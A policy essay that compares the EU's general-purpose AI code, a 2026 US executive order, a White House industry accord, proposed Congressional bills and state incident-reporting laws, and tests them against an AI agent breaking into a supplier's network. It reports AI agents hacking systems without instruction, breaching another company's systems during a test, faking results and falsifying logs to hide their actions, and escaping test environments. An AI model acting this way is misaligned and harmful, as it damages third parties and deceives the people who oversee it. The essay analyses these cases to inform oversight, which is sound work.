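The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models that carry what the EU calls systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it, including Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet its duties under the Act.

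CSET explains that a company that signs the code of practice must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the company must write scenarios showing how each risk could arise. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

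The EU code requires more of a company than the American state laws do, because a developer that finds an unacceptable risk can't comply just by disclosing it honestly. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on its assessments and safeguards before putting the model on the market. But the code sets no numerical threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion, so the company first judges which risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has to decide whether to challenge that judgment.

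The risks in the European code also overlap differently with misuse. Cyber offence includes a model helping a human attacker, so the code covers a criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals he chose himself. The code's definition of loss of control doesn't require any deaths.

### The June order and its secret threshold

Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to design a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

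A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The period ends when the company releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft less than two weeks before. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was that the earlier draft allowed 90 days.

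The cyber test is easier to justify than a test based on computing power, since a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But it doesn't cover other kinds of misuse, so a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but couldn't break into a network would not qualify. The order doesn't mention loss of control, although the test might cover some models that pose that risk, because an agent needs hacking skills to break out of most test environments.

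Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, point out that agencies have a lot of discretion over the criteria and that developers can see little of the threshold because it is classified. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the review framework that followed is also secret, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. A company that has never worked with the government could spend months building a model without knowing whether officials will ask to see it.

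Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing or permit system. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that companies that don't participate may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other firms' models.

The order deals with misuse most directly in its section on crime, which tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally, including by sending an agent to do it. That section is written for cases where a person meant to break the law. If an agent attacks someone on its own initiative, it isn't obvious whom a prosecutor would charge.

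### What six companies promised

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the arrangement.

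The companies also promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord doesn't use the term "loss of control", but this promise describes what happened in the July incidents better than anything in the state laws. It has no minimum threshold for injuries or financial damage. "Unintended" presumably means unintended by the developer, since the accord opens with the aim that technology should behave "as intended". If so, the promise covers both a criminal who tricks a model into hacking and an agent that starts hacking by itself. It also applies during training.

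Nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. A company can therefore choose an auditor it likes and a test it expects to pass. Illinois, by contrast, forbids the most obvious conflicts of interest.

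The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could create antitrust problems, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. It is much safer legally for competitors to agree on how to audit a model than on when to release one, but a discussion of auditing could easily turn into one about release dates.

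### Two bills in Congress

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would do much of this. The bill shares many principles with the accord and the state laws, including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. If Congress passed reporting and audit duties as strict as Illinois's, companies could use the federal rules to comply with the state laws.

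Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and could be fined at least $1 million a day if they didn't. The bill names loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries among the dangers the programme would test for. It defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

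The two approaches differ in whether the government only checks how a company manages risk or can also keep a model off the market. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department the power to block a model, which the June order expressly withholds from federal agencies.

As of early December, there was no public sign that either bill had become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

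### One break-in under each text

Suppose a large developer asks its AI agent to fix errors in the company's own software. Without being told to, the agent breaks into a supplier's network and deletes some files. Engineers stop it after an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier spends $200,000 restoring the files.

Something close to this has happened. According to Nolan, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a safety test. An outside firm's configuration mistake had given the model internet access.

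California's law requires the developer to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury, which didn't happen here. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, but the $200,000 in damage here is far below the required $1 billion. The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but this agent didn't deceive anyone. Because the incident fits none of these, the company doesn't have to report it.

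New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of incident, so their 72-hour reporting deadlines never start. The supplier couldn't fill the gap either. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, but the same definition applies.

The result is probably different under the European code. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A break-in at another company looks like such a breach, though the developer could argue that $200,000 in damage isn't serious.

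The June order doesn't require anyone to file a report. The accord covers the event exactly, because the agent gained access in an unintended way. The developer's internal team would have to fix the problem, and the board committee should hear about it. But the accord includes no commitment to tell the government or the supplier.

Changing the facts shows where the binding thresholds lie.

| What changes | State laws | EU code |
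|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No report | Report within five days if the breach is serious |
| The agent falsifies its logs to deceive the developer | Report if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as above |
| The agent permanently disables part of a power grid, costing $50 million but injuring nobody | No report | Report within two days |
| A patient is injured because the agent shuts down a hospital system | Report if this counts as loss of control | Report if the harm is serious |
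| A criminal directs every step and causes $2 billion in damage | Apparently no report | Report |

The power-grid case is the hardest to defend. A state emergency office would surely want to know that an AI agent had destroyed part of the grid, and the developer might be the only one who knew. Other laws may require the grid's operator to report the failure, but the operator might not know the cause.

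The hospital case depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the state laws don't define. If engineers stop an agent after an hour, the incident doesn't meet the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, but it might meet a broader one. A company's lawyers have reason to prefer the strict definition.

California's rule about deception could apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because some of OpenAI's agents faked results to test a way of hiding their actions. The rule exempts deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

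Keeping the reporting threshold above zero makes sense, because a state office that received every minor mistake by every agent would soon stop reading the reports, and companies might stop looking for problems they had to disclose. But a break-in at someone else's network isn't minor. States could also require companies to report an agent's unauthorized access to a system outside the company, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. New York may be able to do something like this without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements. California already uses a slightly lower threshold in its whistleblower rules, which cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights if it damages property, even if nobody is injured.

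### Does "harmful manipulation" let content control back in?

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the EU's four specified risks that concerns what people believe. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters repeatedly changed the list. Early versions also included infringements of fundamental rights, but the final one does not. Companies must still consider those infringements among the broader types of risk.

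The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. An AI system that poses as 10,000 local residents to mislead a city about a referendum clearly fits this description, and few people would call preventing it censorship.

But the list includes persuasion as well as deception, and democratic politics consists largely of persuasion. An honest campaign that uses a chatbot to write better leaflets is also trying to change the beliefs of a large population. To call the result a "distortion", one needs some idea of what people should have believed instead. Many models were reluctant to write campaign posts in the 2025 free-speech tests. A developer could now describe that reluctance as a safeguard, and the AI Office would have little reason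 to object.

Several features of the code limit this danger. It addresses strategic operations against large populations, and a voter who asks for one angry post about immigration isn't running one. Unlike China's chatbot standard, the code doesn't list forbidden opinions. The company decides how to reduce the risk, so it can restrict fake identities and mass messaging instead of political subjects. It must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so making its model refuse lawful political requests may create one of the risks it is supposed to assess.

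These limits are real, but they depend on how companies and officials test for manipulation. A fair test would have a model argue both sides of each question and measure how much it changes people's minds. A model that moves people equally far in either direction is strongly persuasive, and the tester learns this without deciding who is right. If officials instead asked for less persuasive answers only about migration, they would be controlling content, regardless of the term used in the code.

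The American state laws avoid this problem by leaving manipulation out. They also don't cover the 10,000 fake residents, because misleading a city about a referendum doesn't meet their thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The EU could cover that case with less risk to free speech by removing plain persuasion from its definition and keeping deception and covert targeting.
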